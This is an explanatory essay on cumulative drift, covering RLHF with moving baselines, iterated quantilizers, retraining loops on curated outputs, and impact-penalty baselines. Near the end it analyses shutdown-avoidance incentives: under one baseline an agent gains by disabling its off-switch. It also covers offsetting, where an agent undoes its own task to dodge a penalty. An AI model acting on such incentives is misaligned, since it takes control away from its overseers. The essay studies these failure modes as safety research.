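# How a series of small, cautious steps can carry an optimizer beyond settled human judgment

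## What does it mean for human judgment to be settled?

Cumulative drift is the total distance between the start and end of a long series of small steps. It is a concern with any optimizer. An optimizer is anything that searches for the option scoring highest on some measure, such as a trained AI system or a firm that adjusts its prices every week to raise profit. One obvious safeguard against a strong optimizer is to limit the size of each change, but if the allowance starts afresh after every change, the sum of the changes has no limit. The world can then reach a state that people have no firm way of judging good or bad.

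Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant make some of her everyday decisions. She makes about 200 a week, from which coffee to buy to how to answer an awkward email. Each month the assistant may take over at most five more, and it picks the five that will most raise the share of its choices she leaves unaltered. That share is a proxy, a measurable score that an optimizer pursues in place of what people care about, which here is a life that suits her. The cap of five is a step limit, and every step limit is counted from some starting state, called a baseline. Here the baseline is last month's division of labour, which makes it a moving baseline because it changes every month. If the designers had counted from the day she signed up, a fixed baseline, the assistant would never have made more than five of her decisions. With the moving baseline, it makes all 200 after forty months without ever exceeding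 its cap.

Nearly everyone would say the assistant helps in the first months, when it is choosing coffee and booking the dentist. By the thirtieth month it makes 150 of the decisions, including which friends she sees and which jobs she applies for. Asked whether she is better off than at the start, some of her friends will say the assistant has freed her from drudgery and others that she no longer runs her own life. She may hold both views herself within the same week.

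### Why people agree about familiar cases

Scott Alexander's blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) offers an explanation for this kind of scatter. Grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, yet the person with the strongest arm seldom has the strongest grip, because among very strong people a small mismatch between the two decides who ranks first. The word "strong" covers both and works well for comparing Mike Tyson with an 80-year-old woman, but it doesn't determine which of two champions is stronger when one has the better arm and the other the better grip.

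Alexander argues that happiness is a word of the same kind. In the research he had been reading, Scandinavian countries came first when people rated their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people reported positive emotions, and African countries when people rated how meaningful their lives were. Newer surveys show the same pattern, though some of the countries have changed. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by how people rate their lives. Finland is first, but Costa Rica, which Alexander had contrasted with it, is now fourth, so that contrast has faded. Japan and Indonesia now provide a sharper one. Japan ranks 61st on life ratings and Indonesia 87th. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and combined their answers on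 happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships into an index. Indonesia came first on that index with 8.47, and Japan came last with 5.93.

Wide gaps give no such trouble, because we can compare Denmark with Sierra Leone without first deciding what happiness consists of. In the ranking of life ratings by Helliwell and colleagues, Denmark is third and Sierra Leone is 146th of 147. Sierra Leone also comes last in Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?*, which covers 144 countries in 2024. In Sierra Leone, 32% of people reported enjoyment during much of the previous day, compared with 93% in Denmark.

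People can hold different concepts without noticing. A child learns "happy" from a few clear cases, such as a happy millionaire with a loving family and an unhappy prisoner in chronic pain, and those cases fit several definitions equally well. Two people who learned different definitions as children might agree on 99.9% of questions, in Alexander's estimate, and never discover the difference.

Alexander's post is mainly about morality. People form their moral rules from the same familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor, which is bad, and giving to charity, which is good. A utilitarian (who judges acts by the well-being they produce), a religious believer, and someone who thinks in terms of fixed duties each draw a different rule from those cases, but they all give the same advice about theft and charity. Taken to extremes, their rules lead to very different worlds, which Alexander caricatures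 as a universe of rats on heroin, an eternity of hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and universal libertarianism.

Alexander compares this to the train map of the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it makes no difference which train a passenger boards. Past West Oakland, the Red Line runs to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Alexander admits that the map suits morality better than the metaphor in the post's title, because the person with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, while the utilitarian's best world is an abomination to the religious believer. The same split can occur within one person. His own morality amounts to following both lines at once, so he finds either destination repugnant. Technology can carry people past the point where the lines split. He writes that utilitarianism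 works fine while creating and destroying people is hard. Once it becomes easy, the theory divides into a version that multiplies people and a version that prevents births, and both seem awful to him.

*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that Alexander's correlations are invented. It argues that meaning and pleasant feeling may conflict even in ordinary lives, as they do for soldiers and company founders, and that anyone can redraw his diagrams to support the opposite conclusion. This is a fair criticism of the diagrams, which aren't based on data. It is a weaker objection to the train map, which requires only that several rules fit the same familiar cases and differ elsewhere. The Japanese and Indonesian figures show something like this for two careful measures of how well people live.

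### Values as models with a limited range

According to Goodhart's law, a proxy stops tracking the goal it stands for once someone optimizes hard for the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* gives the simplest version as M = G + e, where M is an option's proxy score, G is its worth on the true goal and e is random noise. Picking the option with the highest M selects for a large e as well as a large G. If G and e are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, an option with a proxy score of 4 has an expected worth of only 2. The formula assumes that G has a value for every option, however strange.

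Charlie Steiner rejects that assumption in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum. He argues that to credit a person with a value, an observer has to build a simplified model of her as an agent with goals. The observer must choose what to do when she gives different answers on different days, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never met. Different reasonable choices lead to different values. Steiner likens an inferred value to the ideal gas law, which describes some systems well within certain bounds but need not be fundamental. An inferred value's domain of validity is the range of situations in which reasonable models of the person broadly agree.

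Optimization can push a system outside that range. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine rate a strange meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth, which has broken down, rates it at 1,000. The average rating is about 102, so a system that maximises the average will serve this meal over one that all ten models rate at 8.

In his last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner describes the region where the models conflict as "the entire notion of human preferences breaking down", not a hidden paradise, and he wants AI systems to be conservative about pushing the world into it. One reader replied that sometimes every option lies outside past experience, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI systems to invent things. Staying within past experience is then impossible, and the useful question is how far outside it to go, and how fast.

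A sceptic can also answer that Steiner has shown only that a person's true values are hard to find, not that she lacks them. The dispute depends on his premise that even complete knowledge of her brain would allow several readings of what she wants. Someone who doubts this premise will expect better science to leave only one.

Alexander acknowledges a similar limit to his argument. He is an ethical subjectivist, who takes morality to rest on people's own conception of it, and he grants that the problem exists only for people like him. An ethical naturalist, who believes in moral facts, will call the far region unknown, whereas Alexander and Steiner call it undefined. The naturalist can therefore gather evidence and weigh rival theories by their probability. Steiner sees no single true theory that the probabilities could be about, and prefers to ask how people would want others to model them.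 But the naturalist still has to rely on intuitions that people formed on familiar cases to find the moral facts, so present judgment is a weak guide to the far region on either view.

### Three tests

The settled region is the range of situations in which people's judgments of better and worse are definite, stable over time and largely shared. A situation that fails any one of these three conditions is unsettled.

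A judgment is settled only if an individual can give a definite answer. Anyone can say whether the millionaire is happier than the prisoner. But when a reader of the LessWrong copy of Alexander's post was asked whether he would kill himself to save 1,000 babies from 1,000 years of torture, he found both outcomes repugnant and answered only that people should keep away from such choices. A person can have strong feelings about a question without having a definite answer to it. Another reader suspected that disgust at both extremes must come from a definite underlying moral system. A third replied that instinctive reactions are raw material for judgment and can be intense even where, on reflection, a person has no judgment to give.

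For a judgment to be settled, the same person must give the same answer later. Views on stealing from the poor easily meet this condition. Steiner's example of a question that may not meet it is destructive uploading, in which a machine copies someone's mind into a computer and destroys the brain. How a person feels about this could depend on the order in which she read certain books.

A person's judgment is settled only if most other people agree with it. One person may be certain that Indonesians live better than the Japanese, and another certain of the reverse, and both may hold their views for decades without settling the question. Familiarity does not guarantee agreement either. Abortion is an old subject on which opinion remains sharply divided, so the settled region has gaps among familiar subjects as well as an outer edge. That edge is blurred, since how large a majority counts as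 "most" is a matter of choice.

The tests have a close precedent in moral philosophy. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls looks for ethical principles by first collecting what he calls considered judgments. For a judgment to count, the person judging must feel certain, and competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases the same way. If a third of them decide one way, a third the other way and a third do not know, Rawls discards all the judgments. He also excludes hypothetical cases and prefers ordinary ones, on which people have had a chance to reflect. His standard is narrower than the settled region, because he consults only people who are informed, reasonable and sympathetic. He then looks for principles that reproduce the considered judgments case by case. Alexander's argument is a problem for this last step, because several sets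 of principles may pass that check and still give opposite advice about cases outside the collection.

### The drift argument

The woman with the assistant began inside the settled region and left it without taking any large step. Arguing that this can happen to people and societies in general requires four claims.

1. People's judgments are settled only in a limited region. A believer in moral facts can accept this too, because the claim concerns what people judge and leaves open what is true.

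2. Small steps from a moving baseline add up in one direction. Random steps would partly cancel one another, but an optimizer chooses every step by the same proxy, and each step tends to continue the last.

3. Approval of each step does not stop the movement. Every month the woman compares two arrangements that differ by five decisions. She may say yes forty times and reach a life that she would have refused on the first day.

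4. The settled region widens more slowly than the steps advance. People do form firm views about new things, and settling speed is the rate at which the region takes in new situations. A reader of the LessWrong copy described inherited morality as the product of many small additions at its edges, made with great patience. If the woman and those around her could reach a shared and lasting view of each new arrangement before the next began, the forty months would do little harm, since she would recognise a bad arrangement while it was still five decisions old.

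## How do small steps add up to a large departure?

The drift argument depends on small steps from a moving baseline adding up in one direction. For the woman's assistant, the steps are easy to add up, since five decisions a month for forty months make 200. An AI system in training has no such list of decisions to count. Training changes its policy, the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible output, so its developers need a measure of how far one policy is from another. They mostly use the KL divergence, which is measured in nats. To calculate it, they take outputs from the new policy, work out how many times as likely each one is under the new policy as under the old, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. If the new policy makes every output it still produces twice as likely as before, its divergence from the old one is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

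### One penalised step

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's choices between outputs, fit a score r(x) that predicts those choices for any output x, and train the model to score highly. This score, called the reward, is the proxy. To keep the model from chasing it too far, they also charge for distance from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training, which serves as the baseline. Training then looks for the policy p with the highest value of

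average of r under p − β × KL(p, p₀)

where p₀ is the reference model's policy and β is the price of one nat. A high β is a tight restraint. The best policy is

p₁(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Each output keeps its old probability, scaled up or down according to its reward.

No other policy beats p₁. Solving this formula for the reward gives r(x) = β × (ln p₁(x) − ln p₀(x) + ln Z). Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms with p₀ and leaves β ln Z − β × KL(p, p₁). Only the second term depends on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when p equals p₁.

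Now suppose that the developers adopt p₁ as the new reference model, as some do in practice, and train again with the same reward and the same β. The same rule gives a policy proportional to p₁(x) × exp(r(x)/β), which is p₀(x) × exp(2r(x)/β). After n rounds the policy is

pₙ(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(n r(x)/β)

A single round from p₀ with a penalty weight of β/n would have produced the same policy. Twenty rounds at the full weight therefore restrain the model only as much as one round at a twentieth of that weight, even though β stays the same in every round.

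With a fixed baseline, every later round uses the same p₀, reward and β as the first, so it gives p₁ again.

### Twenty cheap steps

Suppose a system writes fundraising letters, and we describe each letter only by its urgency x, measured in standard deviations above the average letter that people write. At the start, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Urgent letters raise more money, so the reward is x, and β is 2. Multiplying the normal curve by exp(x/2) moves its mean to 0.5 and leaves its variance unchanged. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the square of the difference between their means, so the first round covers 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats. Each later round moves the mean by another 0.5, which is again 0.125 nats from the previous round's distribution.

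| Rounds | Mean urgency, moving baseline | Sum of the per-round distances (nats) | Distance from the start (nats) | Mean urgency, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 3.125 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.5 |

After twenty rounds, the average letter has an urgency of 10. The original policy would produce a letter at least this urgent about once in 10²³ attempts. But the KL divergences penalized in each round sum to only 2.5 nats, because KL divergence here grows with the square of the gap in average urgency. Twenty equal steps add up to twenty times the divergence of one step, while a single step covering the same gap would have 400 times that divergence.

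The same mismatch appears in the total penalty. Over twenty rounds, the system gains 10 in reward and incurs 2 × 2.5 = 5 in penalties, for a net gain of 5. If the penalty were measured from the starting policy, the same total shift would incur a penalty of 2 × 50 = 100, and an optimizer would stop at a mean of 0.5.

Smaller steps do not prevent a large departure. If the developers double β to 4, each round moves the mean by only 0.25, so the system needs forty rounds to reach an urgency of 10, but the per-round distances now sum to 1.25 nats instead of 2.5. In general, reaching 10 in n equal steps gives a sum of 50/n nats, which approaches zero as the steps get smaller. A hard cap has the same problem as a penalty. A limit of 0.125 nats per round allows a shift of 0.5 every round if the baseline moves, and only 0.5 in total if it does not.

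### Picking from the top tenth, six times

The penalty is only one kind of step limit. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, proposed another in a 2016 workshop paper. Her abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, starts with a base distribution of ordinary options, such as the things human traders do. It ranks these options by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the single best.

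*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the quantilizer's guarantee. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer discards nine tenths of the base distribution and makes each remaining option ten times as likely. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Suppose each option carries some hidden harm that the proxy leaves out, and the harm averages k under the base distribution. The average harm under the quantilizer is then at most k/q. Likewise, if ordinary behaviour causes a disaster with probability c, the quantilizer causes one with probability at most c/q.

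The bound on harm holds only if there is a limit to how much the proxy underrates options, though it may overrate them by any amount. Otherwise a discarded option could have an enormous benefit that the proxy misses, and the loss from discarding it would be unlimited. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, including a pinball game in which an optimizer can run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, the quantilizers, which take a single limited step away from human behaviour, did better on the true goal than a system trained to maximise the proxy. In two of the three, they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of the human players.

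If a quantilizer's output becomes its next base distribution, the effect of each round multiplies. At q = 0.1, the first round keeps the top tenth of the original options, and the second keeps the top tenth of those, or the top hundredth of the original. After six rounds only the top millionth remains, and each surviving option is a million times as likely as at the start. If the original chance of disaster was one in a million, the upper bound on that chance is one in 100,000 after one round. After six rounds the bound is 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

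Each extra round also adds less to the proxy score. If the proxy scores of the original options follow a normal distribution, the top tenth begins 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and the top millionth begins at 4.75. The sixth round raises the threshold by only about 0.5 standard deviations but multiplies the bound on disasters by ten.

The bound on the risk can loosen without the risk rising. If disasters are spread evenly across proxy scores, the top millionth contains no more of them than any other slice of the same size. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect an uneven spread, because part of an extreme score comes from the proxy's error.

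Repetition also reduces the number of draws needed to reach extreme options. A simple way to build a quantilizer is to draw many candidates from a model of human behaviour and return the best, but finding an option in the top millionth takes about a million draws. If developers retrain the model on the selected options after every round, and it reproduces them accurately, each selection takes about ten draws in any round.

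In the comments on the blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one commenter suggested such a loop as a possible safety measure. The model would be asked only for the research of a fairly good biologist, and its outputs would be fed back so that its idea of fairly good research drifts upward. The post's author replied that this seemed better than asking for superhuman research directly, because a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch from human-like to alien reasoning. But the author still thought it entirely plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous model, in which case moving gradually would not help.

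Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, ran into the problem while designing a system that improves itself by repeated quantilization. In his post *Recursive Quantilizers II*, people supply an initial range of safe question-answering systems and a way to score them, and a quantilizer picks from that range. The designers then ask one of the chosen systems for a safe range of successors, ask another how to score them, and quantilize again. Demski observed that the risk bound weakens with every round until it guarantees nothing. He also saw no built-in correction for errors. A poor scoring rule at one stage selects a poor system, which then supplies the range or the scoring rule for the next.

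He considered whether each round might make the systems so much better at recognising disasters that the risk per round would shrink fast enough to keep the total negligible. But he did not see how to argue that the improvement would be large enough.

In a comment below the post, Demski suggested one repair, among others, which is to draw successors only from systems very similar to the present one, so that designers need to assume only that disastrous small changes are rare. He then noted that a small change is hard to define. A successor might give almost the same answers as its parent and differ only in preferring that its own successor have the opposite goals. Checking the children's answers would catch this, but the same change could instead appear only in the grandchildren.

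Demski's other repair is a stopping rule for the problem that "iterated quantilization accumulates risk of drift". Each new system must be better than the current and all past ones, perhaps on several measures at once, including the quality of its reasoning and of its scoring rule. If the process can't safely rule out the earlier systems as better choices, it stops. Demski also suggested, without working out the details, that each round should halve the chance of disaster, which would keep the total risk to at most twice that of the first round. But his scheme relies on the earlier systems to measure the risk, and he noted that one bad estimate in the chain could itself be the disaster.

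### Retraining on people's favourites

A loop of this kind can form without anyone designing it. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and the user selects one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures have gone into a public dataset, and such datasets can be used to train later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied where such a loop leads in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

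In Ferbach and colleagues' model, a person sees K pictures from the current policy and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the picture's reward in that person's eyes. The next model learns the distribution of picks exactly. One round can't make any picture more than K times as likely as before, however high its reward, so K limits the change as 1/q does for a quantilizer. When K is very large, a picture's new probability is its old one times exp(r), divided by a constant. This is the update rule of a penalised step with β = 1 and a moving baseline. After t rounds the exponent is t × r, and Ferbach and colleagues conclude that t rounds of picking and retraining equal one round of RLHF from the first model with β = 1/t.

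The model in this loop is never given a reward, and nobody sets a penalty, but the restraint still weakens in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. If one picture's reward exceeds another's by 1, the odds in favor of the higher-reward picture grow by a factor of 2.7 each round and by a factor of about 22,000 over ten rounds.

For smaller K the equality no longer holds exactly, but the policy still moves in the same direction. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the policy keeps changing as long as the pictures differ in reward. It ends up as the first model's policy restricted to the pictures with the highest reward, provided the first model gave those pictures some probability.

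In one experiment, researchers trained an image generator on the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes. In each round they generated 50,000 new pictures, kept 2,500 of them through best-of-K choices, and retrained the generator on those. A classifier, a program that assigns pictures to classes, stood in for human judges. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, almost all of the generator's output was aeroplanes after ten rounds.

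In the second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The classifier is surer of some classes than others, so this seemingly neutral reward favored those classes, and the shares of the ten classes became more and more unequal. Over the same rounds, a standard measure of how realistic individual pictures are went up. Someone inspecting the pictures one by one would have seen them improve while the collection as a whole lost variety.

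No people took part in these experiments. The theorems assume that the model learns the picks perfectly and that the reward stays fixed, although people's preferences may change with what the model shows them. The equivalence with a falling β, which is the result that matters for cumulative drift, follows from the algebra for any system that fits the description.

### When the steps cancel or level off

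The accumulation formula also holds when the reward changes from round to round. After n rounds, the exponent is the sum of all the rewards divided by β, so whatever the rewards have in common accumulates, while their differences tend to cancel.

Suppose that in every round of the letter-writing example a coin flip determines whether urgency earns a reward or a penalty. Each round still moves the mean by 0.5, but up or down at random. After twenty rounds the typical distance from the start is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2, instead of 10. The average KL divergence from the start is 2.5 nats, exactly the sum of the KL divergences of the twenty steps. It takes 400 rounds for the typical distance to reach the 10 that the directed system covered in twenty. The typical distance still grows without limit, but only with the square root of the number of rounds.

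Even a slight bias changes this in the long run. If the coin favours urgency 55 times in 100, the mean drifts upward by 0.05 per round, while the random part grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, both are about 5. After 10,000 rounds, the drift has reached 500 and the random part only about 50. Mistakes that differ between human raters behave like the random part, and a bias that the raters share behaves like the drift.

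Steps in a constant direction can also level off if the reward peaks inside the settled region. Let the reward be −(x − 1)²/2, which is highest at an urgency of 1, and keep β at 2. After n rounds the mean urgency is n/(n + 2), which is 0.91 after twenty rounds and never passes 1. The letters become more alike, with their standard deviation falling from 1 to 0.3. The distance from the start is 1.2 nats instead of 50. This distance keeps growing slowly as the letters bunch around the peak, so a policy can move away from its baseline without producing anything unfamiliar.

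This safeguard is hard to verify from familiar cases. The peaked reward and the reward that rises forever rank any two letters below an urgency of 1 in the same order, so developers can't learn which reward they have from people who compare only those letters. The two rewards diverge only beyond that point, as the lines on Alexander's train map do after West Oakland.

If the steps shrink fast enough, their sum is bounded. If the reward were simply the urgency and β doubled after every round, the mean urgency would rise by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and would never pass 1. The improvement from each round would shrink at the same rate. Whatever the reward, all the rounds together would restrain the system at least as tightly as a single round at half the first β.

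### Mixing in a fixed reference

Another remedy is to keep the picking the same but change the next model's training data. In each round, a share η of the data is fresh picks, and the rest comes from a fixed reference, such as real photographs or the first model's output. Picking can make a picture at most K times as likely, so we can calculate how far the loop can drift.

Let M be the largest factor by which any output has become more likely than in the reference. At the start M is 1. In the next round the reference data contribute 1 − η to this factor, and the picks contribute at most η × K × M. The new factor is therefore at most

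(1 − η) + ηK × M

If ηK is below 1, each round passes on less than the whole of the previous excess, and the factor can never rise above the value at which this expression equals M. Solving for that value gives

M = (1 − η) / (1 − ηK)

If each pick is the best of two and picks make up 40% of the data, the bound on the factor rises from 1 to 1.4, 1.72 and 1.98 in the first three rounds, and never exceeds 0.6/0.2 = 3. Without the reference data, the bound would double every round and pass a million after twenty. Ferbach and colleagues prove the same limit in different notation and express it as a KL divergence, which here is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats.

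When no later model makes any output more than three times as likely as the reference does, the whole loop has the same safety bound as a single quantilizer with q = 1/3. If the reference produces a disaster once in a million outputs, no later model does so more than three times in a million. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that the reward r still improves, in the sense that the average of exp(r) stays above the reference's as long as the reference's outputs differ in reward.

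The condition ηK < 1 is demanding. When each pick is made from four pictures, as at Midjourney, the picks have to make up less than a quarter of the training data. The limit rises from 4 when their share is 20% to 19 when it is 24%. The limit also depends on the reference staying fixed, which is hard to ensure for web data once models' pictures circulate online.

The condition guarantees a limit, but a loop can stay close to its reference without meeting the condition. Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confident-classifier experiment with two parts real photographs to one part picks. The ten classes kept roughly equal shares, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The experiment kept one picture in twenty. If each pick came from its own batch of twenty, ηK was about 6.7, far outside the range the proof covers.

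### When people disagree

Ferbach and colleagues treat the pickers as a single person with one reward. Real pickers differ from each other, and each is also inconsistent. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random term to each picture's reward to represent both kinds of variation.

Without a fixed reference, the loop still heads for the outputs with the highest average of exp(reward). This average favours strong reactions. If half the raters score a picture 2 and the other half score it 0, its average is about 4.2, while a picture that everyone scores 1 has an average of about 2.7. With many candidates on offer, the loop therefore ends on the picture that divides people. This result assumes that the random terms of different pictures are independent, which is not quite true if the same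 person judges them all. Where the assumption holds, a loop that starts from pictures most people like can end on one that half of them do not like.

The end state is also sensitive to small changes in the reward. Suppose pictures of cats have a reward of 1.00, pictures of dogs 0.95, and everything else less. The loop ends up producing only cats. If the reward for dogs were 0.1 higher, a difference well within survey error, it would end up producing only dogs. Zhao and colleagues prove that, whenever some outputs have rewards just below the maximum, a small change in the reward can lead to a final policy that shares no outputs with the original final policy.

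A fixed reference corrects this if its share exceeds (K − 1)/K, which is equivalent to ηK < 1. Zhao and colleagues show that the loop then converges to the same end state from any starting point. With best-of-two choices, if picks make up 40% of the mix, the distance to that end state shrinks by at least a fifth each round, leaving at most about 1% after twenty rounds. In that case, changing every reward by up to 0.1 shifts the model's probability for any group of outputs by at most ten percentage points at every stage of the loop. For finite K, it is not known whether the loop converges when the reference share is smaller.

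These proofs assume that people disagree to the same extent about every output. That is least likely to be true where human judgment is unsettled, and Zhao and colleagues think strongly uneven disagreement could plausibly disrupt the convergence. The limit on M does not depend on this assumption, because a pick can't make an output more than K times as likely, no matter who picks or why.

With an unlimited number of candidates, the loop converges even with a tiny share of reference data, as long as the reference sometimes produces the favourite outputs. But it may converge to a state far from the reference. Suppose the raters give one picture 2.7 times the weight of any other, and the reference produces that picture once in a million outputs. With 1% reference data, Zhao and colleagues' formula for the end state implies that this picture makes up about 98% of the model's output.

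## Should each step be compared with the last state or with a fixed one?

A fixed reference can hold a training loop near its starting point, so it may seem obvious that designers should always measure from a fixed baseline. But fixed baselines have faults of their own. Researchers have worked these out most carefully for impact penalties. An impact penalty is a charge on an agent, here an AI system that acts step by step, for changing the world relative to a baseline. Designers add one to prevent damage that they did not think to forbid, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest path across a room. At each step the agent receives

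r − β × d(sₜ, bₜ)

where r is the reward for its task, sₜ is the state of the world after step t, bₜ is the baseline for that step, d measures how far apart the two are, and β is the price of one unit of that distance.

### Four baselines

Let N(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Nᵗ(s) the state after t such steps. The table lists four possible baselines and what each would mean for the woman's assistant if one step is a month.

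| Baseline | Formula | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | bₜ = s₀ | Her life on the day she signed up |
| Never acted | bₜ = Nᵗ(s₀) | Her life by now if she had never signed up |
| Stepwise inaction | bₜ = N(sₜ₋₁) | Her life now if the assistant had taken over nothing new this month |
| Present state | bₜ = sₜ₋₁ | Her life at the end of last month |

The never-acted baseline changes as the world does, but the agent's actions can't shift it, so it limits cumulative drift as a fixed baseline would. The stepwise and present-state baselines both start from the world as the agent's earlier actions have left it, so they move as the agent acts. They differ only in whether they include what the rest of the world does during the step.

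*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a sushi restaurant to illustrate the fault of the starting-state baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a certain square, and it can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty measured from the starting state applies to the agent when the customer eats. The agent avoids the penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

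The never-acted baseline solves this problem, because the customer would also eat the sushi if the agent had never acted. It fails when the agent's task is to change something permanently. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. The vase would break without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is 2 for each step the vase stays intact. Over an episode of 20 steps, an agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone ends up with 50 − 40 = 10. An agent that collects the 50 and puts the vase back on the belt after one step, which researchers call offsetting, ends up with 48.

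Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019) to remove this incentive. The agent now receives a penalty of 2 once, when it moves the vase. The next comparison starts with the vase already safe, so leaving it there adds no penalty and putting it back adds another 2.

But a baseline that resets at every step can miss delayed harm. Victoria Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. The vase is still intact at the step when the agent lets go. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the designers forecast what will happen if the agent lets go and then does nothing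 more, compare that with a forecast of what will happen if it does not let go, and penalize the agent for the difference at once.

Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm, but they give it no reason to prevent that harm later. In one of Vika's examples, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the default is that it stays open, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add a wind that blows through the open door and knocks over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door.

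Vika's worst case is a car that must accelerate to reach its destination and will then keep its speed unless the agent brakes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Suppose the penalty for hitting the pedestrian is 10, and departures from the baseline are penalized in either direction. The agent receives the penalty of 10 when it accelerates, because a rollout from that moment ends in a collision. From then on the collision is the default, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking adds up to another 10. The agent therefore runs the light. The never-acted baseline still compares outcomes with one where the pedestrian is alive, so braking spares the agent a penalty of 10.

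The decisions that the woman's assistant already makes are like the open door. The stepwise baseline gives the assistant no reason to hand any of them back, and if the penalty counts departures in both directions, the assistant would be penalized for doing so.

### Measuring the distance

A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This measure gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible act, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to get there, where γ is a number just below 1, and it is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is

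d(sₜ, bₜ) = average over all states y of max(R(bₜ; y) − R(sₜ; y), 0)

An act is costly under this measure if it puts many states out of reach that the agent could have reached from the baseline.

Turner and his co-authors measure ability instead, in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designers write down a set of extra goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect in the long run if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The penalty for an action is

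sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

and the designers divide it by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, do nothing) so that its size does not depend on how they scaled the goals. The extra goals can be random. An agent that breaks equipment becomes worse at almost everything the equipment could have been used for, and in the experiments five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

An example with AUP also shows what goes wrong with the present-state baseline. Suppose one extra goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on, and γ is 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. The agent will be switched off at the next step unless it disables the switch. In the present state it can still do that, so its attainable value is 250. Accepting the shutdown lowers that value to almost nothing, for a penalty of about 250, while disabling the switch brings no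 penalty. The stepwise baseline reverses these penalties, because its default is to do nothing and be switched off. In a reply to Vika's post, Turner said that he liked the present-state baseline a lot but that it led to "some pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". The present-state baseline also penalizes the agent for changes that happen on their own during the step, so the sushi problem returns with each square the belt moves.

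Even the stepwise baseline protects the switch only if the designers use rollouts. If the shutdown is two steps away, an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch afterwards, so waiting has a value of 249. Turner and colleagues point out that the penalty for disabling the switch early is then only 250 − 249 = 1.

### Tests in small grid worlds

Both groups tested their penalties on simulated agents that move around a small grid. Krakovna and her co-authors used the sushi world, the vase world and a third in which a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, and a slightly longer path pushes it aside. They combined three baselines (all but the present state) with three measures of distance and trained each agent for 10,000 episodes. They scored each agent from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the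 desired one. They tried eight values of β for each combination and reported the best.

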